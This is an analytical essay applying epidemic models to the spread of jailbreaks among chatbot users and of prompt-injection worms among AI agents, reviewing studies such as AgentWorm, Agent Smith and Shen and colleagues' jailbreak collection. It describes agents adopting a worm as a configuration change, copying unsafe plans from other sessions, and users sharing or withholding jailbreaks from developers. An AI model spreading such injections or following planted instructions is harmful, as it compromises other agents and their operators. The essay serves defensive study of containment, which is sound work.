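*AgentWorm* extrapolates from its trials to an epidemic by assuming 40,000 agents that mix homogeneously, five contacts per agent in each "interaction cycle", and a fixed chance per cycle that someone cleans an infected agent. In all 90 separate trials, the worm was still in the agent's configuration after five restarts, so recovery has to come from outside. Since cleaned agents can catch the worm again, the model is SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible).

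If people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the projection settles at 95–97% of agents infected, depending on which model the agents run. If they clean half per cycle, it settles at 37–58%. The paper concludes that frequent cleaning alone cannot contain the worm.

The figures labelled R0 on the paper's curves, as noted earlier, count new infections per cycle. The figures for a whole infection, 21 to 32, come from this formula, in which k is the number of contacts per cycle and v the share of infected agents that people clean per cycle:

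R0 = ln(1 + k × success rate) / −ln(1 − v)

For Minimax-M2.5 with 5% cleaning, this is 1.65/0.051, or about 32, compared with 84 when counting in whole cycles. The formula's figure is lower because, in the formula, newly infected agents can infect others within the same cycle, so each one needs a lower rate to produce the same growth.

| What is counted | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 | Implied herd-immunity threshold |
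|---|---|---|---|
| New infections per cycle | 2.0 | 4.2 | 50–76% |
| New infections per case, continuous rates | 21 | 32 | 95–97% |
| New infections per case, whole cycles | 40 | 84 | 97.5–99% |

The difference between the first row and the other two would matter when planning a defence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of agents running Minimax-M2.5 were immune. Each infected agent would then cause only 0.84 new infections per cycle, so the first row implies that the worm would die out. But only one infected agent in 20 recovers per cycle, so the number of infected agents would keep growing rapidly. The second and third rows lead to almost the same advice, to protect nearly every agent, because once R0 is above 20, even a large error in it barely changes the immunity threshold.

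Nearer the threshold, small choices in the arithmetic change the result more. If people clean half of infected agents per cycle, a calculation in whole cycles, with each clean agent meeting five random others, settles at roughly 60–66% infected instead of 37–58%. The paper also reports that the worm dies out if agents have one contact per cycle and people clean half of the infected ones each cycle. At the average success rate of 0.63, its formula gives an R0 of 0.70. But if an infected agent can spread the worm before each round of cleaning, it causes 0.63 new infections per cycle for an average of two cycles, so R0 is 1.26 and the worm survives.

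The paper's estimates of speed are not entirely consistent either. It first estimates that agents running Minimax-M2.5 near total infection within about five cycles, but later gives seven or eight. The later estimate is more plausible, because growth by a factor of 5.2 per cycle turns one infected agent into about 3,800 after five cycles, less than a tenth of the population.

### How much depends on the guesses

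The paper calls its assumed five contacts per cycle conservative, but this is hard to judge because the projection does not define how long a cycle lasts. For the same reason, it is unclear whether an operator who cleans 5% of infected agents per cycle would be negligent or excellent.

The best defense of the simple model is that its qualitative result holds under very different guesses about contact and cleaning rates. If 5% of infected agents are cleaned per cycle, the measured success rates put R0 above one as long as an agent has one suitable contact every 8 to 17 cycles, depending on the model. The assumed contact rate could therefore be 40 times too high and the worm could still spread, even among agents running the most resistant of the five models. The margin is much smaller if half of infected agents are cleaned per cycle. An agent would then need about one suitable contact per cycle,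 somewhat less for Minimax-M2.5 and somewhat more for Kimi-K2.5.

Real contact rates could be low enough to matter. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured exposure and adoption separately. A clean agent that read an infected file adopted the infection 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the files that clean agents read were infected. Every model had the same schedule of who read what, but exposure varied more between models than adoption did because some models copied the infection into their own files less reliably. A projection based on measured adoption and assumed exposure may therefore leave the more important factor unmeasured.

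*AgentWorm* predicts slower spread outside the laboratory. In real channels, messages from people and other agents would compete with the worm for an agent's attention, someone might notice an odd request to change a configuration, and some operators would have changed the default settings. All three lower the chance of infection per contact, and the second also shortens infections. The main question is whether together they would reduce R0 by a factor of two or 50, and the trials can't settle it.

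Attempts to fill the gap with general security data have made little progress. Schastlivaia and Karjauv (2025) estimated an R0 for eight kinds of agent deployment and got values from 0.002 to 2.35, but they guessed how connected the agents were.

### What the simple model gets right

A single reproduction number measures how far outbreaks spread, separately from how often they start. People who test one agent at a time can easily confuse the two. Wu and colleagues base their account of how groups of agents go wrong on this distinction. Their test agents rarely did harm until they inherited another agent's harmful work. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which goes wrong spontaneously. With an R0 of 0.5, that failure leads to an average of two cases in total, including itself. With an R0 of 3, it could set off an epidemic that infects most of the company's agents. Halving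 the rate of spontaneous failures through better training would only delay the epidemic by a day or so, unless the training also made agents less likely to copy each other's mistakes.

In the model, a defender can halve R0 by halving the number of contacts, halving the chance of adoption or cleaning infected agents twice as fast. Which is easiest depends on the system, and an operator can compare them without knowing exactly how the agents are connected. The experiments in which agents could be reinfected support the SIS model's prediction that an infection may level off at a high share of hosts instead of dying out.

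However, almost all of the evidence comes from laboratory populations, and most of it concerns prompt injection. *AgentWorm* distinguishes its attack from a conventional jailbreak because the infected agents treat the worm as a legitimate change to their settings, so the attack does not have to override a refusal. *Agent Smith* did spread a jailbreak, but among small models from 2023 that the experimenters had told to chat at random. Wu and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

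For jailbreaks that people find, post and try on chatbots, these experiments estimate at most the chance that an attack works, which is one of the three factors in R0. They include no users who decide whether to share the attack, no forum where strangers can find it months later, and no developer who can block it everywhere at once.

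## The case for a reproduction number that allows for uneven contact

People who share jailbreaks differ from one another far more than sessions of the same agent do. Most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues traced posted a single jailbreak, while 28 kept working on theirs for months. This variation does not by itself rule out using the threshold for users, because the threshold does not depend on equal contact. Uneven contact changes the calculation of R0, sometimes by a large factor, but an infection can still invade only when R0 exceeds one.

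### How Anderson and May dropped equal contact

Anderson and May made this correction themselves in the 1980s. In *Spatial heterogeneity and the design of immunization programs* (1984), they split a population into groups, with different transmission rates within and between them, and looked for the best way to eradicate an infection. In related work, Anderson found that a programme focused on the densest groups can succeed with lower overall coverage than the equal-contact formula requires. But differences between age groups can raise or lower the required coverage, depending on how transmission changes with age.

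HIV called for a bigger correction, because numbers of sexual partners vary so much. May and Anderson (1987), in *Transmission dynamics of HIV infection*, argued that reducing partner change among the most active people would have a disproportionate effect. May and Anderson (1988), in *The transmission dynamics of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)*, give the full derivation. They sort people into groups according to i, the number of new partners a person has per unit of time. In each group, the number infected changes at the rate

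dY_i/dt = iβX_i × (ΣjY_j / ΣjN_j) − vY_i

Here β is only the chance of infection per partner, since i now carries the contact rate. The fraction in brackets is the chance that a partner is infected, with each person weighted by activity. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so X_i is close to N_i. Multiplying each group's equation by i and adding them all up gives an equation for W = ΣiY_i, the number of infected people weighted by their contacts:

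dW/dt = (β⟨i²⟩/⟨i⟩ − v)W

Angle brackets mean an average over the whole population. The infection grows when the expression in round brackets is positive, so

R0 = (β/v) × ⟨i²⟩/⟨i⟩ = (β/v) × (m + σ²/m)

where m is the mean number of contacts and σ² the variance. The effective contact rate is therefore the mean of the squares divided by the mean. Active people count twice over, because they are more likely to catch the infection and also pass it to more people. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the effective rate is double the mean, and surveys of gay men in the 1980s typically found more variation than that.

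The correction also matters when estimating R0 from the share of people infected. About half the gay men in some large American cities already had HIV when May and Anderson wrote. Under the usual final-size formula, an R0 of only about 1.4 is enough to infect half a population. Because the number of partners varied so widely between men, May and Anderson thought the true R0 had to be about 5 or more.

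### A worked example

In an invented example, 90% of users have one contact a week at which they could pass on a jailbreak, and 10% have 21. The chance of adoption is 0.1 per contact, and people keep sharing for a week. The mean number of contacts is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3, which would give an R0 of 0.3, and the jailbreak would soon disappear. But the mean of the squared contact numbers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 441 = 45, so the effective contact rate is 45/3 = 15 and R0 is 1.5. R0 is higher because the 10% with 21 contacts account for 70% of all contacts, and so make up 70% of new sharers.

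The next table shows what happens when some users are immune, meaning that they won't take up the jailbreak for whatever reason.

| Who is immune | Share of all users | Effective reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1.5 |
| Users chosen at random | 33% | 1.0 |
| Every user with one contact | 90% | 1.47 |
| About a third of users with 21 contacts | 3.4% | 1.0 |

The 33% comes from the formula 1 − 1/R0. In the last row, each busy user contributes 441 to the sum of squares, so making busy users who amount to 3.4% of all users immune lowers the mean square from 45 to 30 and the reproduction number to one. Making all the quiet users immune hardly lowers the reproduction number.

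An overall immunity rate is therefore nearly meaningless here unless one knows who is immune. *An elaboration of theory about preventing outbreaks in homogeneous populations* makes this point about real vaccination programmes, using a simple model to show that officials cannot compare average immunity with the equal-mixing threshold when groups differ or mix mainly among themselves. *The critical vaccination fraction for heterogeneous epidemic models* gives explicit conditions under which vaccinating only one or two groups is enough.

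Uneven contact also makes an outbreak smaller than equal contact would at the same R0. If sharers lose interest for good, as in an SIR model, an R0 of 1.5 under equal contact leads to 58% of users adopting the jailbreak. In the example, May and Anderson's final-size equation gives about 10%, made up of 59% of the busy users and 4% of the rest. The jailbreak reaches the busy users first, which leaves fewer of them to recruit. By the time 5% of all users have adopted it, each new sharer recruits fewer than one other on average.

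Tavori and Levy (2024), in *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses*, studied how an administrator could exploit this effect when handing out a limited number of anti-virus licences. Protecting the heaviest spreaders first seems best, but administrators often cannot identify them, partly because activity changes over time. They therefore assumed that the administrator knows only how activity varies within each part of the network, and protects machines at random within it. In their simulations, allocations that ignored this variation could do tens of per cent worse. They also considered waiting until the virus had removed the heavy spreaders, and proved that any delay leads to more infections before herd immunity.

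The benefit depends on heavy spreaders not returning to a jailbreak once they have dropped it. If users can take it up again, as in an SIS model, the outbreak lasts longer.

A further difficulty with jailbreaks is that reading, unlike sex, is not mutual. The squared term appears because the same people have many chances both to catch the infection and to pass it on. If the busy 10% in the example reach 21 readers a week but read no more than anyone else, they make up only 10% of new sharers. The average new sharer then reaches three people, and R0 falls back to 0.3. The formula needs the correlation between how much people read and how much they share, but a count of posts per account measures only sharing.

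### Computer viruses and the vanishing threshold

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied these ideas to computer viruses, modelling them as SIS infections on a network where machines exchange programs with particular neighbours instead of with anyone at random. The follow-up study, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), drew on incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had caused incidents there, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold.

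The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially. Local exchange of software explains this, because an infected machine soon has no clean neighbours left to infect, even when most other machines are clean. The roughly linear growth in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments may have a similar cause.

In 2001 Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani found that the internet has no epidemic threshold, so a virus could spread and persist however weakly infectious it was. According to Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses*, they had looked at data on real digital epidemics and noticed that these behaved very differently from biological ones. They attributed the difference to the internet being "scale-free", meaning that a few nodes have very many connections.

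In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k connections is proportional to k^(−γ). When γ is between 2 and 3, the mean number of connections approaches a finite value as the network grows, but the mean of the squares keeps rising. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ in the HIV formula therefore has no upper limit. In an infinite network, R0 exceeds one for any chance of infection above zero, so the epidemic threshold disappears.

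In 2001, Alun Lloyd and Robert May linked the result to this older work on uneven contact and pointed out the limits of the argument. Real networks are finite, so the best-connected node has a finite number of connections, the ratio is finite, and a threshold exists. For example, if γ = 2.5 and every node has at least one connection, the ratio is about the square root of the largest number of connections. If the busiest node has 10,000 connections, an infection spreads once β/v exceeds about 1%. Using only the mean of three connections would put the threshold at 33%.

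A finite network therefore still has a threshold in principle, but this may be of little practical use. If a survey missed the biggest hubs and found nobody with more than 100 connections, the estimated threshold would be 10%, ten times its true value. Rare hubs largely determine R0, and a sample is also most likely to miss them. If a prompt-sharing site counts as a hub, it could affect R0 more than all the ordinary users combined.

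When researchers know the whole network, they can replace the averages with a table that has a 1 wherever two nodes are connected and a 0 elsewhere. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) uses a standard SIS result that puts the threshold for β/v at one divided by the table's largest eigenvalue, a growth factor explained below. The result treats each neighbour's infection as independent.

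One of Hoang and Nguyen's networks records physical contacts among 369 residents of the English town of Haslemere, after they had removed the most connected people. Residents had 4.4 contacts on average, which suggests a threshold of 0.23, but the eigenvalue gives 0.16. Hoang and Nguyen also proved that no community within a network can have a lower threshold than the whole network. In a simulation with β/v at 0.296, the infection persisted in all eight of Haslemere's communities, including two that could not have sustained it on their own.

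On a star, a network with one hub connected to many leaves, an SIS infection can persist at a very low infection rate because the leaves keep reinfecting the hub. Göbel, Klodt and Krejca (2026), in *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars*, studied how temporary immunity after recovery changes this. Earlier work had shown that, with such immunity, an infection cannot last extremely long on a single star, however infectious it is, because the hub eventually stays immune long enough for every leaf to recover.

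Göbel and colleagues proved that an infection again survives for a very long time when a network has enough large stars (hubs and their neighbors) with connected hubs. In a network of n nodes, (ln n)² stars suffice, or about 190 for a million nodes, if the stars are large enough and the infection rate is above a threshold. A small, fixed number of hubs is not enough. If this result applies to jailbreaks, a forum that temporarily blocked a jailbreak could interrupt its spread among its readers, but this would do much less if many forums copied from one another.

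### Several kinds of host at once

Contact counts cannot describe hosts that differ in kind. Epidemiologists handle these with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new cases of each type one case of each type causes. The users in the worked example fit into one:

| | Caused by a busy user | Caused by a quiet user |
|---|---|---|
| New busy sharers | 1.47 | 0.07 |
| New quiet sharers | 0.63 | 0.03 |

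A busy user causes 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 new cases, 70% of them among other busy users. A quiet user causes only 0.1. Multiplying the current numbers of cases by the table gives the next generation. When this is repeated, the mix of types soon settles, and the total then changes by the same factor each generation. That factor is R0, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and here it is 1.5, as before. An outbreak that starts with one quiet user will probably die out, but it can grow if it reaches a busy user.

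Wu and colleagues adapted the matrix to agent sessions running on different families of models. In the notation used so far, with k_ab for the rate at which an infected session of type a passes material to sessions of type b, their entries are

K_ba = (k_ab/v_a) × q_ab

Here v_a is the rate at which infected sessions of type a recover or are contained by an operator, and q_ab is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe plan. q_ab is an average over different "doses", since a recipient may get all or part of another session's work, with or without a complete harmful action.

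How messages are routed can matter as much as which model is used. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of sessions on two models, one that adopts unsafe plans 90% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time, and each infected session contacts an average of 1.5 others before it stops. If sessions contact both models equally, R0 is 1.5 × 0.65, or about 0.98, just below the epidemic threshold of 1. If sessions send the same number of messages but contact only others on the same model, R0 rises to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and an outbreak can take hold among sessions on the more susceptible model.

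Wu and colleagues also give equations for how often outbreaks start and how large they get when R0 is below one. If sessions face M independent opportunities to go wrong, each with a small probability p, the chance of at least one seed is 1 − (1 − p)^M, or roughly Mp while that is small. The expected total number of cases from a starting set of cases v₀ is

E[C] = 1ᵀ(I − K)⁻¹v₀

which adds up every generation: the original cases, those they cause, those that these cause, and so on. (I is the identity matrix, and 1ᵀ simply adds up the types.) With a single type and one initial case, it reduces to 1/(1 − R0). In the company's mixed arrangement, one seed leads to 40 cases on average even though R0 is below one.

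They warn against inferring R0 from one-step tests of harm, because R0 also depends on how many sessions each infected session reaches. A model that adopted unsafe plans in 95% of such tests would have an R0 of only 0.48 if each infected session reached an average of 0.5 sessions, while one that adopted them in 40% would have an R0 of 2 if each reached five. Those percentages are the highest and lowest rates in their adoption benchmark. Limited capacity, repeated contacts between the same sessions, shared causes of failure and policy checks can also shift the threshold.

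The contact rates depend partly on settings that nobody chose with contagion in mind. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that one common tool put supposedly separate runs on the same network by default, another gave each project its own network, and a third switched networking off.

The group version of the theory also has rigorous mathematical support. In *A Law of Large Numbers for SIR on the Stochastic Block Model*, Borgs, Huang and Ikeokwu (2024) proved that an SIR epidemic on a large random network made up of several communities follows a fixed set of equations. The equations track the connections that infected hosts have not yet used, because a connection that has already carried the infection cannot produce another case. The proof relies on herd immunity. The infection must eventually pass that threshold, after which it dies out too quickly to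 affect the final total much.

### Users and deployments in one matrix

A matrix can also combine the two hosts that caused trouble earlier, users who spread jailbreaks and deployments that comply with them:

| | Caused by a sharing user | Caused by a jailbroken deployment |
|---|---|---|
| New sharing users | a | b |
| New jailbroken deployments | c | d |

The largest eigenvalue is

R0 = ½[a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

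If users never learn jailbreaks from deployments, b is zero and R0 is the larger of a and d. For ordinary chatbots, which do not infect one another, d is also zero, so R0 equals a, the number of new sharers per sharer. The number of deployments each user jailbreaks then has no effect on R0.

That number still affects how much harm is done. Suppose a = 0.8 and c = 50. One initial sharer then leads to five sharers in total, including the first, and together they jailbreak 250 deployments, while R0 stays at 0.8. A company that inferred an epidemic from those 250 incidents would have the size of the problem right but would misidentify its cause.

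A small amount of feedback from deployments to users would raise R0 above 1. If one new user learned the jailbreak for every 100 jailbroken deployments, perhaps because some deployments publish their output automatically, b would be 0.01 and R0 would rise from 0.8 to about 1.2. Deployments that publish text could therefore be worth restricting even if they rarely spread the jailbreak.

Patching deployments lowers c. With b at zero, this reduces the number of successful jailbreaks but has no direct effect on R0. It slows sharing only if it also lowers a, by making the jailbreak less worth passing on. How far a falls depends on what users do when a jailbreak fails. Suppose that a is 2 and developers patch half of all deployments at random. If each new user tries one deployment and gives up if it fails, a falls to 1. If each tries three, the jailbreak works on at least one 87.5% of the time,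 and a falls only to 1.75.

### Changing the shape of an agent network

Experiments can test the effect of contact structure directly by keeping the agents the same and changing who talks to whom. Men, Cao and colleagues did this in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (2024), using 20 agents running Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One agent tried to spread false answers to factual questions. Despite the title, this was misinformation in the agents' memories rather than a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the agents had no request to refuse.

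The agents talked in pairs for 150 rounds. The table gives the peak share of answers that matched the false answer, averaged over towns that differed in how many agents already knew the right one.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary false information | Self-copying version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 17% | 69% | 91% |
| Line | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| Star | 14% | 20% | 39% |

Network shape matters. On the line and star networks, the ordinary version of the attack did little better than no attack, because it weakened as agents retold it. By the second step of retelling, it no longer ranked above correct information when agents searched their memories, and from the third step it no longer ranked above even irrelevant information. When every agent could talk to the attacker, few retellings were needed. The chance of infection fell with distance from the source, which a model with a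 fixed β would not capture.

In fully connected towns, the ordinary version's peak fell from 97% with six agents to 32% with 100, while the self-copying version's fell only from 100% to 85%. This is roughly what one would expect if the attacker had to mislead most agents itself in the ordinary version, while infected agents did much of the misleading in the self-copying version.

The star may have done poorly, despite the danger of hubs, because Men and colleagues matched agents one to one in each round, so the hub could talk to only one of its 19 neighbours at a time. They did not test a random network, or a star in which the hub posts a message once and every neighbour reads it.

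## The case that jailbreaks spread by broadcast and reinvention

In both the equal-contact and uneven-contact models, every new case comes from an existing one. But people can also get a jailbreak from a website, from a post by a jailbreaker with a large following, or by working one out alone. If most people who have a jailbreak got it in one of these ways, the population of users has no threshold, because jailbreaks keep reaching people whether or not ordinary users pass them on.

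### Adding an outside source

In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a model of product adoption in which some buyers respond to outside influences such as advertising, and others to people who have already bought the product. An SIS model can include both routes too. Let y be the share of users who hold a working jailbreak, β the rate at which holders pass it on, v the rate at which they forget it or lose interest, and ε the rate at which people without it pick it up from outside. Then

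dy/dt = (ε + βy)(1 − y) − vy

When ε is zero, this is the ordinary SIS model, and a population in which nobody holds the jailbreak stays that way. When ε is above zero, y grows at rate ε even if it starts at zero. The infection-free state no longer exists, so it makes little sense to use R0 to determine whether a few cases could invade it.

In an invented example, the outside rate is 0.02 per week, the contact rate 0.05 and the forgetting rate 0.1. R0 is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the jailbreak would die out if it spread only by contact. With the outside source, the share of users who know the jailbreak, y, settles at about 24%, the solution to 0.02 − 0.07y − 0.05y² = 0. The table varies the contact rate and holds the other two rates fixed.

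| Contact rate per week | R0 | Long-run share, no outside source | Long-run share, with outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 50% | 57% |

The jailbreak persists without the outside source only if R0 is above one. When the source is present, the share of users who have the jailbreak rises smoothly as R0 increases, with no threshold at one.

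The best remedy also changes. Halving the contact rate lowers the share from 24% to 20%, while halving the outside rate lowers it to 15% and making half of all users immune lowers it to 10%. In this model the share reaches zero only if everyone is immune, even though no immunity is needed under the herd-immunity formula because R0 is already below one.

This argument depends on the size of the outside source. Most real infections have some outside source, and epidemiologists still find thresholds useful. If ε were 0.0001 per week in the example, about 0.2% of users would hold the jailbreak at an R0 of 0.5 and about 50% at an R0 of 2, which is in practice a threshold. The case against a threshold therefore needs evidence that outside sources reach people about as fast as people lose interest, or at least not hundreds of times more slowly.

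### Forums and websites

The records that Shen and colleagues collected from December 2022 to December 2023 offer some support. Most accounts posted a single jailbreak. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the collection contains jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. The researchers extracted only posts in certain formats, so they will have missed some, but most members probably only read. A reader who uses a jailbreak without passing it on is a dead-end host, as a jailbroken chatbot usually is.

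At the other extreme, the busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. Accounts like this could be broadcasters, but the records don't include how many people read their posts.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks each month. From September, prompt-collection websites, especially FlowGPT, supplied more than 75%. Visitors to such a site can search for a jailbreak and use it without dealing with another user, which is close to what Bass meant by an outside influence.

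Some of the apparent move to websites may be a boom in explicit role-play on one site, FlowGPT, and may have little to do with the jailbreaks that matter most for spread. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 distinct texts that the same project had labelled as jailbreaks, a larger set than the 1,405 in the original analysis. They confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks and set aside 1,036, all from FlowGPT, as role-play scenarios written for a single purpose.

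Jailbreaks also rarely appeared first on websites. They reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord, so somebody had usually copied them over. That suggests a short chain of contacts followed by a broadcast. The pattern weakened late in the year, when more groups of similar jailbreaks began on websites, and two of the 11 largest groups appeared only on FlowGPT.

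More recent counts can't show whether the shift lasted. Of the attacks that Gasmi and colleagues collected in 2025, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. They did not monitor prompt-collection websites. They monitored Twitter/X, where a prominent jailbreaker can reach a large audience at once, but it has no share in their breakdown. Their data are a single snapshot, and their diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical. They also removed near-duplicates before the analysis, which reduced 312 texts to 198. That was sensible for testing models, but the 114 discarded texts would have been the best evidence of copying.

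### Inventing the same jailbreak twice

If jailbreaks are easy to invent, many people will come up with one without getting it from someone else. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) sampled about 104,000 of 2.2 million chatbot conversations. They compared the complexity of jailbreak attempts and ordinary conversations, using measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. The difference was negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three. People in communities that test AI systems for weaknesses did not write noticeably more complex attempts than the general public. If an attempt takes no more skill than an ordinary chat, reinvention should be common.

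The weak point of Creo and colleagues' study is how it identified jailbreaks. It counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the model's replies were rated toxic too. This method would count an exchange of insults and could miss a polite but effective jailbreak. Piet and colleagues' work suggests that this matters a lot. They took messages from one of the same collections, ran them through a model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic output. Only 54 contained a jailbreak, so Creo and colleagues may mostly have measured the complexity of rude messages rather than of jailbreaks.

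*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies the techniques that participants used in a jailbreaking challenge, provides more direct evidence. It found that 36 participants had used the same family of technique on its own, and that this family succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks. But the paper does not establish where the participants got the idea. Some may have invented it, and others may have read about it years earlier.

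Reinvention is much more plausible for techniques than for texts. The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, or roughly 400 words, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts posted alongside them. Two strangers may well think of the same approach, but they won't write the same 400 words, so when nearly identical long texts appear on several platforms, people have copied them. People who improvise short attempts using the same approach may have copied it or thought of it independently.

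### Publishing and withholding

The reach of an outside source depends on whether the people who find jailbreaks publish them, and some choose not to. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection. One large group of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, compared with an average of 23 days.

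In the model, withholding a jailbreak pushes ε towards zero for everyone outside the private group, so the threshold returns and the jailbreak spreads only if members pass it on quickly enough. But a private jailbreak may keep working for longer, because developers can read public forums too. Publication therefore creates a larger outside source that might not last as long. Nobody has measured whether publishing or withholding leads to more use in total.

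Researchers face the same choice about what to publish. Gasmi and colleagues decided to report any attack that scored at least 80 out of 100 on their risk scale to the developer within 48 hours and keep it out of public documents for 90 days. The highest score in their data was 47, so no attack qualified. Shen and colleagues released their collection for other researchers to use, as did Piet and colleagues. This helps people who build defences, but it also puts many jailbreaks in one place. Creo and colleagues worry most about academic work on sophisticated attacks, because publishing it broadcasts methods that ordinary users could copy but would never have invented.

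### Votes as a growth curve

The votes on JailbreakChat are the closest thing to a growth curve for individual jailbreaks. The Internet Archive saved copies of the counts, and Piet and colleagues recovered 188 of them, from February to December 2023. They removed jailbreaks that needed several messages or were not universal, which left 76 jailbreaks. Some of these dominated for a time before others overtook them, which looks much like a series of epidemics.

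Fitting an SIS or SIR curve to these counts has several problems. A vote doesn't show when the voter first used the jailbreak or where they heard of it. Users could change their votes at any time, so a fall in the count might mean that people had stopped using a jailbreak or that it had stopped working. There are several copies from some days and none from others, and Piet and colleagues filled the gaps with straight lines.

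They also discarded everything before each jailbreak's peak day, which they treated as the day it became known. This was reasonable for training software to detect jailbreaks, but it makes the remaining data unusable for estimating R0, because the early growth contains most of the information about transmission. An estimate would require the archived counts.

Even the full counts would be misleading, because the site ranked jailbreaks by votes. A jailbreak near the top got more visitors and therefore more votes, which kept it near the top. So votes could grow faster and faster even if no voter had ever spoken to another.

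More generally, a growth curve is weak evidence of how something spread. Epidemics produce an S-shaped curve, while a constant outside source on its own produces one that is steepest at the start. But publicity that builds up gradually also produces an S-shape, and so can differences in how eager people are to adopt. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) compared Twitter posts that had spread in very different ways. (This Anderson is Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist.) In its sample, the post that had spread most like a broadcast and the one that had spread most like a virus had almost indistinguishable growth curves.

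### Reposting is transmission

Defenders of the epidemic model can reply that someone who copies a jailbreak from Reddit to Discord has transmitted it, and that this happens often. In Shen and colleagues' data, about nine in ten groups of similar jailbreaks were small, averaging two accounts on two sources, such as a subreddit or a Discord server, over 42 days. The 11 large groups averaged 24 accounts on seven sources over 208 days. The researchers suggest that effective jailbreaks get reposted and adapted while the others soon vanish, as one would expect if some had a reproduction number above one and most did not. Most accounts posted only once, but this is compatible with the model because a single post can recruit several new sharers.

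But a count of 24 accounts doesn't show whether they copied a jailbreak from one another in a long chain or all copied it from the same famous post. To find out, researchers need to know the shape of the cascade, which is the tree that links each person to the one they got the jailbreak from.

Goel, Watts and Goldstein tested the comparison with disease in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, citing Anderson and May's textbook as the source of the analogy. They reconstructed cascades in seven settings, including news stories and videos on Twitter, an online game, a Facebook application and a paid phone service. Between 73 and 96% of cascades consisted of a single adopter. Depending on the setting, 94 to 99% of adoptions were by people who had started a cascade or were one step from someone who had.

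Small outbreaks are normal for diseases too. Bird flu has probably jumped to humans many times and usually infected only a handful of people, but the rare pandemics account for nearly all the cases. The researchers looked for an online equivalent of these pandemics and found none. Large cascades were too rare and too small to change the average, which was between 1.1 and 1.4 people per cascade. The four largest were all on Twitter and spread only a few steps. In two of them, almost everyone got the item directly from one user with a huge following.

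The later Twitter study covered about a billion cascades and introduced a measure of their shape, structural virality. For a cascade of n people it is the average number of steps between two of them, where d_ij is the distance between persons i and j:

structural virality = Σ d_ij / (n(n − 1))

If 99 people copy a jailbreak from one post, the structural virality is 1.98. If 100 people pass it along one to the next, it is about 34. Among image and video cascades with 10,000 or more reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, and most of their popularity came from one big broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports the same pattern for very large cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo.

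These results can't simply be applied to jailbreaks. Petitions on Twitter had a median structural virality between 7 and 8, equivalent to a tree three or four generations deep. Goel and colleagues suspected that this was because petitions have few large broadcasters, while celebrities with millions of followers post images and videos. Jailbreaks may be more like petitions, since few celebrities repost them. However, some websites collect jailbreaks, and a cascade drawn from reposts would miss everyone who looked one up there.

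The findings also apply to people, not AI agents. In all seven settings, people deliberately decided whether to adopt something and whether to pass it on. The first study left out email viruses, which spread without the victim's consent, and noted that some had infected millions of computers over many generations. A prompt injection that passes between agents is much closer to an email virus than to a shared video.

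### Broadcasters and hubs

The same spread can be both a broadcast and an epidemic. Goel and colleagues simulated an SIR infection on a network of 25 million accounts, a few of which had enormous followings. The simulation best matched Twitter when each account passed an item to an average of 0.5 others. They call this figure the basic reproduction number, but it uses only the mean number of followers. With such large hubs, its epidemic threshold is close to zero rather than one. As on Twitter, most simulated cascades died out at once and a few became large. The model reproduced how rare large cascades were and how viral they were on average, but not how much their shapes varied.

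A prominent jailbreaker who learned a jailbreak from a follower is thus a hub in a contact network, and the methods for uneven contact apply, whereas one who invented it is an outside source. Structural virality can't distinguish these cases, because it is 1.98 whether the person at the centre of the 100 invented the jailbreak or got it from one of the other 99. *Innovation adoption* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring where the cascade began, and *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) offers one that takes the starting point into account. Reducing sharing among ordinary users would leave well-known accounts with less to broadcast if they mostly repost what others send them, but not if they mostly invent their own jailbreaks.

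### Data that could settle the question

Goel and colleagues needed to know who posted each item, when, and whom that person followed. Discord servers and prompt-collection websites don't usually provide a record of who reads whom. An earlier experiment avoided this problem by giving every visitor to a Yahoo website, where people described kind acts, a personal link to share. The company could then see who had brought in whom, even when the link had travelled by email, and it traced about 59,000 participants this way. Researchers could hardly release a working jailbreak with tracking links, but a website that already hosts jailbreaks could record where its visitors come from.

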